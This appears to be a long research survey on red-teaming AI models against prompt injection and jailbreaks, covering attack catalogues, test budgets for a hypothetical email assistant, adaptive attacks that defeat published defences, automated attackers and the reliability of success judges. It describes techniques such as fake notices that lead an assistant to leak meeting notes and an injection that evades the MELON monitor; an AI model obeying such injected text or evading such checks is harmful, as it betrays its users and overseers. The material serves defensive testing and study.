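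Software then standardised the names, replaced known aliases and removed duplicates, which left 2,521 attack groups. For each group, the software first looked for a catalogue entry with the same name and then for one with a similar spelling. These two steps placed fewer than 5% of the groups. Gemini handled the rest by comparing each attack's description with the list of entries. Its instructions were to match attacks by mechanism rather than name, and it could also classify something as not an attack or as fitting no entry.

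The team reviewed the 161 groups that had no matching entry and dropped them all. Papers had presented 41 of these as new. Most of the 41 were umbrella terms, attacks on training or other material outside the catalogue's scope. About eight were borderline, but the team decided that none was a new type of attack.

People designed the hierarchy, so Gemini could only assign attacks to existing entries. This keeps the structure stable, but a model that has to choose from a list may put an unusual attack in the closest entry without anyone noticing it was unusual.

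### One attack with 29 names

GCG, the gradient search for nonsense strings, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. AutoDAN, another automated attack, has 11 names in 259 papers. Anyone who counted names would therefore count the same attack many times. They could also count two attacks as one, because two different methods called AutoDAN appeared at about the same time, as Inie and colleagues note.

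Comparing spellings can't solve either problem, so Iyer and colleagues wrote more than 50 clusters of name variants by hand, along with rules for when not to merge names. A category's name must not be merged with the name of a technique in that category. If "gradient-based attack" were treated as the same thing as GCG, every other gradient method could end up under GCG too. The team also worked out what ambiguous abbreviations meant and kept different techniques separate when they shared a name.

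Names also affect how much of the research looks new. The team reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty and rejected 33. Of those rejected, fifteen were general category labels, nine were duplicates from the same paper, five were rediscoveries that didn't credit the earlier work, and four were naming collisions.

### Overfull entries and empty ones

Even after merging, one entry can contain many different attacks. The six catch-all entries that Iyer and colleagues most want to divide contain 361 of the catalogue's 2,360 attack groups, or 15%. Their rule is to split an entry where the attacks work through different mechanisms. For example, they would divide the 67 attacks in the GCG entry into token-level, attention-aware, multi-coordinate and checkpoint-based versions. They have left the splits for a later edition.

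That division would help researchers compare search algorithms, but it would be less useful to someone testing the email assistant, because all four versions might produce similar gibberish. Splitting the large entry for image perturbations seems more urgent, because a tester has to prepare those attacks in quite different ways.

At the other extreme, 106 of the 507 entries contain no attacks from the papers. The team added them from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. Examples include hiding instructions in audio or in calendar invitations. Someone testing the email assistant can use these entries to remember to check invitations, even if the papers they have read cover only email.

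The drawback is that a reader may mistake an untested idea for a known attack. The total of 507 also makes the literature look larger than it is, since the papers support only 401 entries. A catalogue should clearly mark which entries are untested ideas.

An attack may have been studied even if its entry is empty. Iyer and colleagues found that their collection contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey. The catalogue already had entries for all the techniques in the 18 missing papers, because other papers in the collection cited them. The collection seems to miss papers much more often than techniques, although the comparison used only one survey.

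### How accurate the pipeline is

Experts judged 184 of 200 classifications by Gemini correct (92.0%, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right category but the wrong entry. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, at 73%, but that figure is based on only 15 attacks.

The overall figure depends on how strict the expert is. Of the two experts who classified 115 attacks independently, one accepted 92% of Gemini's classifications and the other 72%. In most of their disagreements, the stricter expert wanted a more specific entry in the same branch.

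Iyer and colleagues also measured agreement between the two experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attacks on which the experts agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.84 for the 24 cells of the grid and 0.70 for the 507 entries. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified the 200 attacks, it chose the same cell as Gemini for 80.5% and the same entry for 63.0%. Counts are therefore fairly dependable for broad groups but rough for individual entries.

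To check the extraction step, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had extracted 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%, and everything it extracted was a real attack. The true recall may be lower, because the expert saw Gemini's output before reading eight of the 13 papers.

All nine attacks that Gemini missed were lesser-known. Some appeared in the same paragraph as GCG or AutoDAN and in as much detail, yet Gemini picked out only the famous ones. Iyer and colleagues suspect that the model picks out attacks that appeared often in its training data. This bias is a problem when updating a catalogue, because new attacks are usually the least known. The researchers expect it to matter less when an attack is a paper's main contribution, since the paper then describes it at length.

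### How consistently people and models apply PIAtlas

An attack can have several labels in PIAtlas, so two labellers may agree on some and disagree on others. Damianakis and Psounis therefore use a score called micro-F1. It pools the labels from all the attacks and computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + a + b}$$

where $m$ is the number of labels that both labellers gave, $a$ the number that only the first gave, and $b$ the number that only the second gave. Suppose a person gives the planted email three labels, and a model gives it the same three plus one more. The score for that email is $6/7$, or about 0.86.

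A language model labelled 8,663 attack texts and had to quote the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the text exactly. The first author then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels. The author's labels agreed with the model's at a micro-F1 of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. Two runs of the model on 64 texts agreed with each other at 0.99 and 0.97.

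These scores are high partly because nearly every attack gets the instruction label, which makes agreement on that label almost automatic. Leaving that label out would lower the score from 0.97 to about 0.94 if the texts had an average of two class labels each. The person whose labels served as the reference had also helped write the rules, so the comparison shows that a model can apply them as one of their designers intended. Outsiders working from the written rules might agree less. The comparison also didn't cover the 131 sub-techniques, where the differences are finest.

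### When to add or remove a class

New techniques can join PIAtlas fairly easily, but a new class has to meet four conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody could describe it as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. A defence exists that targets it and differs from the defences against the existing classes.

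A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. One example is many-shot priming, which fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. Damianakis and Psounis classify it under fabricated dialogue, a technique for faking the source.

The third condition prevents a single unusual experiment from changing the whole structure. The fourth is harder to justify, because attacks often appear before anyone has a defence against them. An attack that met the first three conditions but had no matching defence would have no proper place in PIAtlas, just when testers most needed to know about it.

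Two classes of techniques should merge if models turn out to handle both in a single decision, or if every technique in one would fit in the other without changing how it works. Damianakis and Psounis accept that merging persuasion with false situations would make sense, but they keep the two separate to preserve the difference between giving a model a reason to obey and changing the setting.

### How MITRE grades and updates ATLAS

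Whereas PIAtlas requires several sources for a new class, ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE uses three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By these definitions, EchoLeak by itself would make its techniques "demonstrated", since only researchers are known to have used it. The 106 entries that Iyer and colleagues added without a paper would each need at least one successful experiment for the lowest grade. The grades don't measure how often a technique succeeds or how common it is. A technique may stay at "feasible" because its victims haven't noticed it.

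MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, and took 14 of its 16 tactics from the older ATT&CK catalogue. The latest figure below comes from MITRE's data file, archived in *MITRE ATLAS*. The figure for version 5.5.0 comes from ThreatConnect, whose security software uses ATLAS.

| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | MITRE |
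| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | Vectra AI |
| 5.5.0 | Between February and May 2026 | 16 | 97 | ThreatConnect |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | *MITRE ATLAS* |

These counts leave out sub-techniques, of which version 5.5.0 had another 58.

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the eight months after September 2025. Attacks on agents account for part of the increase. The September update added techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools. But Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE also made contributing easier and switched to monthly releases. The faster growth doesn't show that attackers were inventing techniques that much faster.

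Frequent updates create work for users. In September 2025, MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a company with test results under the old name has to match them to the new one. Software that uses ATLAS can also fall behind. ThreatConnect went straight from version 4.9.1 to 5.5.0, so its product lacked the September additions for at least five months. A test report that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version.

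### Whether to publish a detailed catalogue

A catalogue that helps a red team can also help an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas to guide their own automated attacker. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think the benefits to defenders substantially outweigh it. They published no attack code, and their descriptions are too general for anyone to reproduce an attack without the original papers, which were already public.

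The last point is weaker than it looks, because collecting and sorting scattered material saves an attacker time. Machine-readable formats may save even more. MITRE publishes ATLAS data in such formats, along with code for an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue.

Still, attackers may not be limited by a lack of knowledge. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes criminals and other attackers using AI agents to break into computer networks. The agents use existing techniques, but faster and against more organisations. The alert is about ordinary networks, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on AI models, but it suggests that attackers can do a lot of damage with techniques that defenders already know.

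Defenders also have more use for a complete list than attackers do. The assistant's developers have to consider every kind of message that might get an outsider the meeting notes, while the outsider needs only one that works. Keeping the catalogue secret would hurt small companies most, because they can't afford to compile their own.

The case for publishing is much weaker for working attack texts than for descriptions of techniques. Along with PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis released 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public datasets. Most of the contest entries among them failed, but the collection records which ones succeeded where the organisers published the results. An attacker could use those records to skip the failures, which would probably save more effort than any list of techniques. If an attack works on a product in use, it makes sense to withhold the text until the developer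 has fixed the fault, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak.

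## How do testers choose which techniques to try?

No red team can try everything in a large catalogue. Running each of PIAtlas's 131 sub-techniques 40 times through each of the seven delivery routes into the email assistant would take 36,680 runs for only one attacker goal. A sensible order is to drop the techniques that the threat model rules out, rank the rest, reserve some effort for untried ones, and then revise the plan as results come in.

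### A budget for the email assistant

The assistant's threat model is an outsider who can send about twenty emails but can't see the replies. The team can therefore exclude techniques that require reading each answer or changing the model's weights. If outsiders can't write to the company's shared folders, the team can also exclude attacks that use documents in those folders. Attachments and calendar invitations remain candidates because they arrive by email. The team should record the reason for each exclusion, since a dishonest employee could use some of the routes that an outsider can't.

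To rank what is left, testers can estimate how much harm an attack would do, how likely it is to work and how many runs it would take to find out. One simple score is

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{harm} \times \text{chance of success}}{\text{runs needed}}$$

Testers can also adjust the ranking to reflect what real attackers are likely to try. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple techniques and attacks on the whole system. They point out that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings that methods like GCG produce.

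Suppose the team can do at most 400 runs. The estimates below are invented. Harm is rated from one to ten, and the score is multiplied by 100.

| Test | Harm | Chance of success | Runs | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake application notice in an email, to steal the notes | 10 | 30% | 40 | 7.5 |
| False records policy in an email, to steal the notes | 10 | 20% | 40 | 5.0 |
| Encoded or translated request in an email, to steal the notes | 10 | 15% | 60 | 2.5 |
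| Fake notice in a calendar invitation, to steal the notes | 10 | 20% | 80 | 2.5 |
| Fake notice in an email, to delete a calendar entry | 2 | 40% | 40 | 2.0 |

The calendar deletion is the most likely to work but ranks last because it does little harm. The team sets aside 80 runs for techniques with no track record and 100 for following up on results. That leaves 220, exactly enough for the first four tests. The scores are only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate them. If the invitation's estimated chance of working were 40% instead of 20%, it would tie with the records policy.

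Reserving runs for untried techniques matters because a ranking based on past success tends to keep those techniques at the bottom. With 80 runs, the team could try 16 untried techniques five times each. This would reliably catch only techniques that work often, since one that works 10% of the time would fail all five runs 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

Now suppose the fake notice works in 6 of its 40 runs and everything else fails. At 15% per message, an outsider with twenty independent tries would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, so the team already has a serious fault to report. More successes with the same notice would add little. The team would do better to use the 100 remaining runs to find out which part of the notice matters and to explore near misses, such as a policy email that made the assistant draft the message but ask for approval.

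Even this budget is small by the standards of real attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest against an email assistant. Teams that beat a text classifier first failed an average of 89 times, and those that beat a language model acting as a filter first failed an average of 506 times. The numbers varied greatly between teams, but 40 failures with one technique still seem to be weak evidence that it can't work.

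### Why replaying known attacks is not enough

Replaying attacks that worked elsewhere takes less effort than writing new ones. A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers replay unchanged against each target. But it mostly measures whether developers have dealt with those particular attacks, so it is a weaker test of whether the system can withstand an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence.

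In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes to adapt attacks to the defence. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose whichever of gradient search, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search they thought most likely to break it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

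| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The application repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on adversarial examples makes the model resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
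| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags injections | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a different task exposes injected actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. These low rates were accurate for those attacks but were almost useless for predicting how often a new attack could succeed.

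Attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, show how an attacker adapts. MELON runs the agent normally, then runs it again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text and not from the user. The search found some attacks that happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker also knew MELON's design, it soon learned to tell the model to ignore the injection if it was summarising a file, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

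Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when the target was a classifier, its confidence score after each attempt. They tested whether each defence could be broken and didn't measure how hard that would be for an ordinary attacker, so the results don't mean that an outsider with twenty emails would succeed 95% of the time. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

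Surviving an automated adaptive attack doesn't prove that a system is safe either. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's attempts, but it shows that the search missed attacks that people found.

### Fixed sets as regression tests

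Static sets are still good for regression testing, or checking after each change that old faults haven't come back. The attacks stay the same, so a large change in the results must come from the target or from chance, and repeated runs can reduce the effect of chance. No one has to search for new attacks, so a company can run the set on every release. If the developers of the email assistant repair the fault behind the fake notice, they can keep the six successful runs as a regression test.

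An old attack that still works also reveals a real fault. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from a contest, unchanged, on models the contest hadn't used. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Against Meta SecAlign they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks in existing benchmarks. All these models are now old, but the comparison suggests that a fixed set of varied, human-written attacks can reveal faults that a few templates miss.

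Fixed attack sets become less useful as developers learn to defend against them. AgentDojo's standard attack now succeeds in only 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. If developers train on the regression set, a good score may show only that the model has learned those texts. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping attacks from the same team or contest phase together when dividing data between training and testing, so that near-copies don't end up in both.

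### What people choose against a live defence

The same contest shows which techniques people choose when they face defences. Contestants knew roughly how the defences worked and faced no penalty for failing. They couldn't see the assistant's output, but after each submission they learned which steps had succeeded, such as getting past the filter or making the assistant send mail.

The 4,000 contest templates that Damianakis and Psounis sampled use a very different mix of mechanisms from their 4,663 curated benchmark templates.

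| Mechanism | Contest templates | Curated templates |
|---|---|---|
| Faking the source | 76% | 35% |
| Obfuscation | 69% | 5% |
| Social engineering (giving a reason to comply) | 67% | 29% |
| Changing the apparent situation | 4% | 14% |

A tester who chose techniques by how often they appear in benchmarks would therefore test obfuscation and faked sources too little against a defended email assistant. The defences may not have caused the whole difference, though. The contest used one application and a narrow set of goals, while the curated templates come from 13 benchmarks that cover many applications and goals. Contestants also submitted variations on their own attempts, so a few persistent teams could strongly influence the percentages.

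One benchmark, ASB, also distorts the curated figures. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains almost no social engineering or obfuscation. Without it, social engineering would appear in about 52% of the curated templates and obfuscation in about 9%. Much of the gap in social engineering therefore comes from the mix of benchmarks, but the gap in obfuscation remains very large.

Disguising an instruction well enough to pass a filter also seems to make the model less likely to follow it. In the contest's first phase, the assistant called its mail tool for about 19% of the emails that the defences detected, but for only 4% of those that got past them. If the email assistant has no filter, testers should probably start with undisguised instructions and try obfuscation later.

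A list of techniques can also help produce new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from successful contest attacks and write 500 new prompts based on them. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2 without revision.

### Sweeping a catalogue or improving one attack

AUTOPI, which Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, works through a whole catalogue and uses feedback to revise its failures. For each scenario, a combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, it goes through four steps:

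1. **Seed.** AUTOPI tries a fixed attack, in this case AgentDojo's standard one.
2. **Sweep.** For each of 132 sub-techniques, a language model reads the definition, usually with an example, and writes one short injection for the scenario. The list is PIAtlas's 131 sub-techniques plus an entry for nonsense strings.
3. **Diagnosis.** A judge reads what the target did and says why an injection failed. For example, the target may have treated it as data or noticed that it looked out of place. The judge doesn't suggest a fix.
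4. **Rewriting.** The first model writes up to three new versions of each failed injection. It keeps the sub-technique but tries a different angle, and it can see the document that will surround the text.

AUTOPI stops at the first success, so it makes at most $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts per scenario. A tester can also skip the sweep and use every attempt to rewrite the seed. The choice is between exploring (trying different kinds of attack) and exploiting (improving one that already shows promise).

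Damianakis and Psounis compared the two strategies on 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates below for the rival methods Climbing the Hill and PIMiner are at the same total computing power, including preparation, as the full sweep.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, improving the seed | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
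| AUTOPI, sweeping and rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |

The technique counts for the two rivals come from longer runs of 100 attempts per scenario, so the comparison in that column favors them.

Improving the seed broke more scenarios because the seed was a strong attack written for this benchmark. But 99% of the successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and no new technique appeared after the 100th attempt. The sweep had found 24 techniques by then and later found seven more. When Damianakis and Psounis combined the sweep with a longer, 601-attempt run of improving the seed, the share of broken scenarios rose only from 68.2% to 70.6%, but the number of working techniques rose from 20 to 32. The sweep is the better choice for a team that wants a list of different faults to repair. Improving the best attack, or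 using a trained attacker if one is available, is better for a team that only wants to know whether a determined attacker can get in.

Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, which shows how much it had learned in training. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this training took at least 78 hours on one graphics processor, and they include that time in the comparison. The true cost was probably higher because its developers trained it partly against paid models.

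The advantage of improving a seed attack depends on starting with a good one. On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, AgentDojo's standard attack broke none by itself. Improving it broke 12 scenarios and sweeping broke 14, compared with 16 for PIMiner and 15 for Climbing the Hill. These differences are too small to rank the four approaches.

The results on Claude Haiku 5.5 are even closer. Improving the seed broke 6 of 97 scenarios, the same number as the sweep, and each of the two rivals broke 5. Damianakis and Psounis say their success rate is 20% to 50% higher than recent attackers', but that amounts to one or two extra scenarios. The seed broke four of the sweep's six scenarios on the first attempt, and up to 528 further attempts per scenario added only two. These results are good evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists these attackers, but very weak evidence about which attacker is best.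 The sweep's successful attacks used nine techniques, compared with seven for Climbing the Hill.

AUTOPI's design limits what the results show. It is given the user's task and can read the agent's visible replies and actions, which the outsider in the email example can't do. The same Qwen model wrote the attacks, diagnosed the failures and served as the main target, so a stronger attacking model might produce different results. AUTOPI also doesn't learn from its successes.

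The order of the sweep also affects which techniques appear in successful attacks. AUTOPI tries most forms of source-faking early and obfuscation near the end, so in many scenarios it succeeds before it reaches obfuscation. In the full sweep, 54 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful attack, but for some of them the reason may be that they came too late in the order. The attacking model also does not always follow its instructions. Only 73% of the injections that first broke a scenario in the sweep contained the sub-technique AUTOPI had specified.

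AUTOPI specifies one sub-technique at a time, but most real attacks combine several. Testing every pair would take 8,646 attempts per scenario before any rewriting, so testers would have to choose the most promising pairs.

Bhatt and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their exploring attacker. One tuned agent found five confirmed attacks, all of the same type, while a group of three differently configured agents found two attacks, each of a different type. Both results come from a single random seed, and their experiments showed that single-seed results are unreliable.

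### Learned success rates and expert judgement

Testers can also let a program choose the next technique. A multi-armed bandit method balances repeating the technique that has worked best so far with trying others to learn how well they work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies one such method, Thompson sampling, to 30 published jailbreaks, allowing five attempts per harmful request.

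For each jailbreak, the program keeps a probability distribution over its success rate, $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$. It starts from the jailbreak's past success rate $p$, with

$$\alpha = 5p + 1, \qquad \beta = 5(1-p) + 1$$

Before each request, the program draws a random number from each jailbreak's distribution and tries the jailbreaks in order, starting with the highest number. A success adds one to that jailbreak's $\alpha$, and a failure adds one to its $\beta$. A jailbreak with a past success rate of 60% starts with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, an average of 57%. After five failures in a row, the average falls to 33%, so the program usually tries another jailbreak first. It still sometimes starts with this one because the draws are random.

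The experiments compared this with a fixed ranking by past success and with rankings by a language model that read descriptions of the jailbreaks and the target. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 92% of requests and within five attempts for 99%, which left almost no room for improvement. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded on the first attempt for 36% and within five for 77%. The language model's ranking raised those figures to 39% and 79%. When GPT-5.2 was protected by a defence that reconstructs the intent behind a request, the language model's first-attempt advantage grew to 19 percentage points. Feedback from earlier requests also helped most when a defence had made past success rates misleading.

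Past success rates can mislead even without an added defence. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, tested two gradual attacks on several models, one built around programming requests and the other around security questions. The security attack succeeded more often on Llama 3.1 8B (85.0% against 57.5%), but the programming attack succeeded more often on Amazon Nova Pro (77.5% against 44.5%). A tester who used one model's ranking to choose an attack for the other would have started with the weaker one.

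Testers also need to judge results reliably to learn from them. RedTWIZ probes a target, then schedules the attacks that its judges score highest, so a false success can lead it to spend later attempts on attacks that don't work. One judge that Horal and colleagues tried caught 98.8% of the malicious code in their test data, but only 62.5% of the code it flagged was malicious. They chose a judge that caught only 75.0% because 88.2% of the code it flagged was malicious.

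Bandit methods need many attempts as well. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an attack that works 20% of the time from one that works 10% takes about 200 runs of each, which is the email assistant's whole budget of 400 runs. A bandit can act on weaker evidence, but with that budget and dozens of techniques, its choices would still be mostly guesswork. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among attack styles, likewise outperformed a rival only when it had enough queries to explore. The styles it favours can then show where a model is weak.

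A bandit algorithm that too strongly favors what has worked can also narrow the search. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that an aggressive bandit succeeded more often than a more cautious one but gradually concentrated on the areas that worked best. The cautious version avoided combinations that failed, and it did not obviously neglect any area.

Expert judgement suits a new product, a small budget or a rare but severe harm, because testers then have too few results to learn from. Experts can think of new delivery routes, whereas a bandit algorithm can choose only from the options someone has given it. But experts may favour the techniques they know, and they can't easily keep track of thousands of results.

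For the email assistant, people should therefore choose the routes, the harms and the first techniques. A bandit algorithm becomes useful later if the company runs thousands of tests on each release and software can check whether the notes reached an outside address. The company should reserve some runs for techniques the algorithm has stopped selecting, because a change to the model or its filters may make them work again.

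## When does an attack count as a success?

A program, a person or a language model may judge whether an attempt succeeded, and the judge's errors can distort the reported success rate. How testers combine the verdicts also matters, because two targets with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how many scenarios an attacker who keeps trying would eventually succeed in.

### Programs, people and models as judges

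If the attacker wants the target to take an action, a program can usually judge the result. For the email assistant, it could search the test mail server's log for a message to the outside address that contains a phrase from the invented notes. This search takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the program finds only what its author thought of, so it would miss notes that the assistant had translated or put in a web address.

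Harmful replies are harder to recognise. According to Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. This can be misleading. One collection that Mu used contains 330 replies to jailbreaks from GPT-4o mini, an old model. None was a refusal, yet people judged only 73 (22%) to be successes. The others engaged with the request without giving the attacker what they asked for.

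Human graders can spot empty replies, but they are slow and expensive, so most large studies have a language model grade replies against written criteria. In Xu and colleagues' definition, this judge compares the target's reply with the original harmful request rather than the disguised prompt the target received, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

Judges that break the decision into parts seem to do better. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. When both used the same language model, JADES agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the 330 replies and StrongReject on 93.0%. A JailbreakBench judge that gives a single overall verdict agreed on 85.5%.

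That last figure is worse than it looks, since a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged about 85 replies as successes and was right about 55 of them. It would have reported an overall success rate of 26%. This is fairly close to the true 22%, but only because the 30 or so false successes partly cancelled out the 18 real ones it missed. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't show that a judge classifies individual replies correctly.

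### What people count as harmful

Human labels depend on the instructions the labellers received. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used a stricter definition in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They counted a reply as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's original goal. This included replies that apologised before giving the instructions, but not those that agreed to help and then gave only safe generalities.

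The looser definition makes sense for testing whether safety training holds. To measure real-world danger, testers need the stricter definition and, ideally, a check that the instructions would work. Timm and colleagues required technical answers to be detailed enough for an expert to assess, but they didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Even under the looser definition, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found many false successes. A model judge had flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them (22%). On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. These were unusually hard cases, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, and the targets were old open-weight models. Most judges would do better on a full set of replies. But the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes, so errors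 among them inflate the reported success rate.

Adding more judges may not help. On several harmful requests, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### How to check a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample of replies and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. The two error rates that matter are the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes and the share of real successes that it misses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 labelled replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it reported about 17% more successes than people did. Of three general-purpose models used as judges, the worst caught only 6% of the harmful replies, so it reported less than a tenth as many successes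 from the same replies.

Timm and colleagues had five red-teamers label 600 replies, with a second person labelling a fifth of them. The two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). The automated judge, which scored compliance, relevance and the presence of expected harmful details, agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of replies. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

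A false-positive rate of 2.3% is low for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one false positive grows with repeated attempts. If a judge with that rate scored 100 failed attempts on one scenario, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one success about 90% of the time ($1 - 0.977^{100}$). A method that tries thousands of variations can therefore appear to break a target that never gave harmful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting it as broken. When few replies are flagged, people can also read them.

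Contests can let participants appeal the judge's decisions. In Gray Swan's contest with AISI, the institute helped calibrate the automated judge and reviewed every appeal by hand. But contestants have little reason to appeal an undeserved success, so appeals mostly correct for successful attacks the judge missed.

### Per-attempt success and success within k attempts

Suppose a team makes $k$ attempts at each of $n$ scenarios. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within $k$ attempts:

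$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le k}s_{ij}$$

If the attempts are independent and each attempt at scenario $i$ works with probability $p_i$, the expected ASR@k is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A per-attempt success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across scenarios. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red defines success as an average over all attempts, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections is a per-attempt rate. The same figure would result, for example, if attacks succeeded on 0.05% of attempts in every scenario, or on 5% of attempts in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others.

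| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if all are equally weak | Scenarios broken if one in 100 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.0% |

The difference is small for an outsider who can send the email assistant twenty messages, but very large for an attacker with 1,000 tries. The two cases also need different fixes, because a developer can study one weak scenario in detail but not a small weakness spread across all of them.

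If attempts are independent, the even spread is the worst case for a given average, but an attacker that learns from its failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. GPT-Red's rehearsals didn't count as attempts during training. If OpenAI also left them out of the count in its evaluation, each attempt may represent many queries.

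A single project may use "attack success rate" in more than one sense. In an experiment on how rehearsal helps an attacker, Wallace and colleagues use it for the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which is ASR@k.

### Why two success rates often can't be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

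One study reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. It generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while GCG generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

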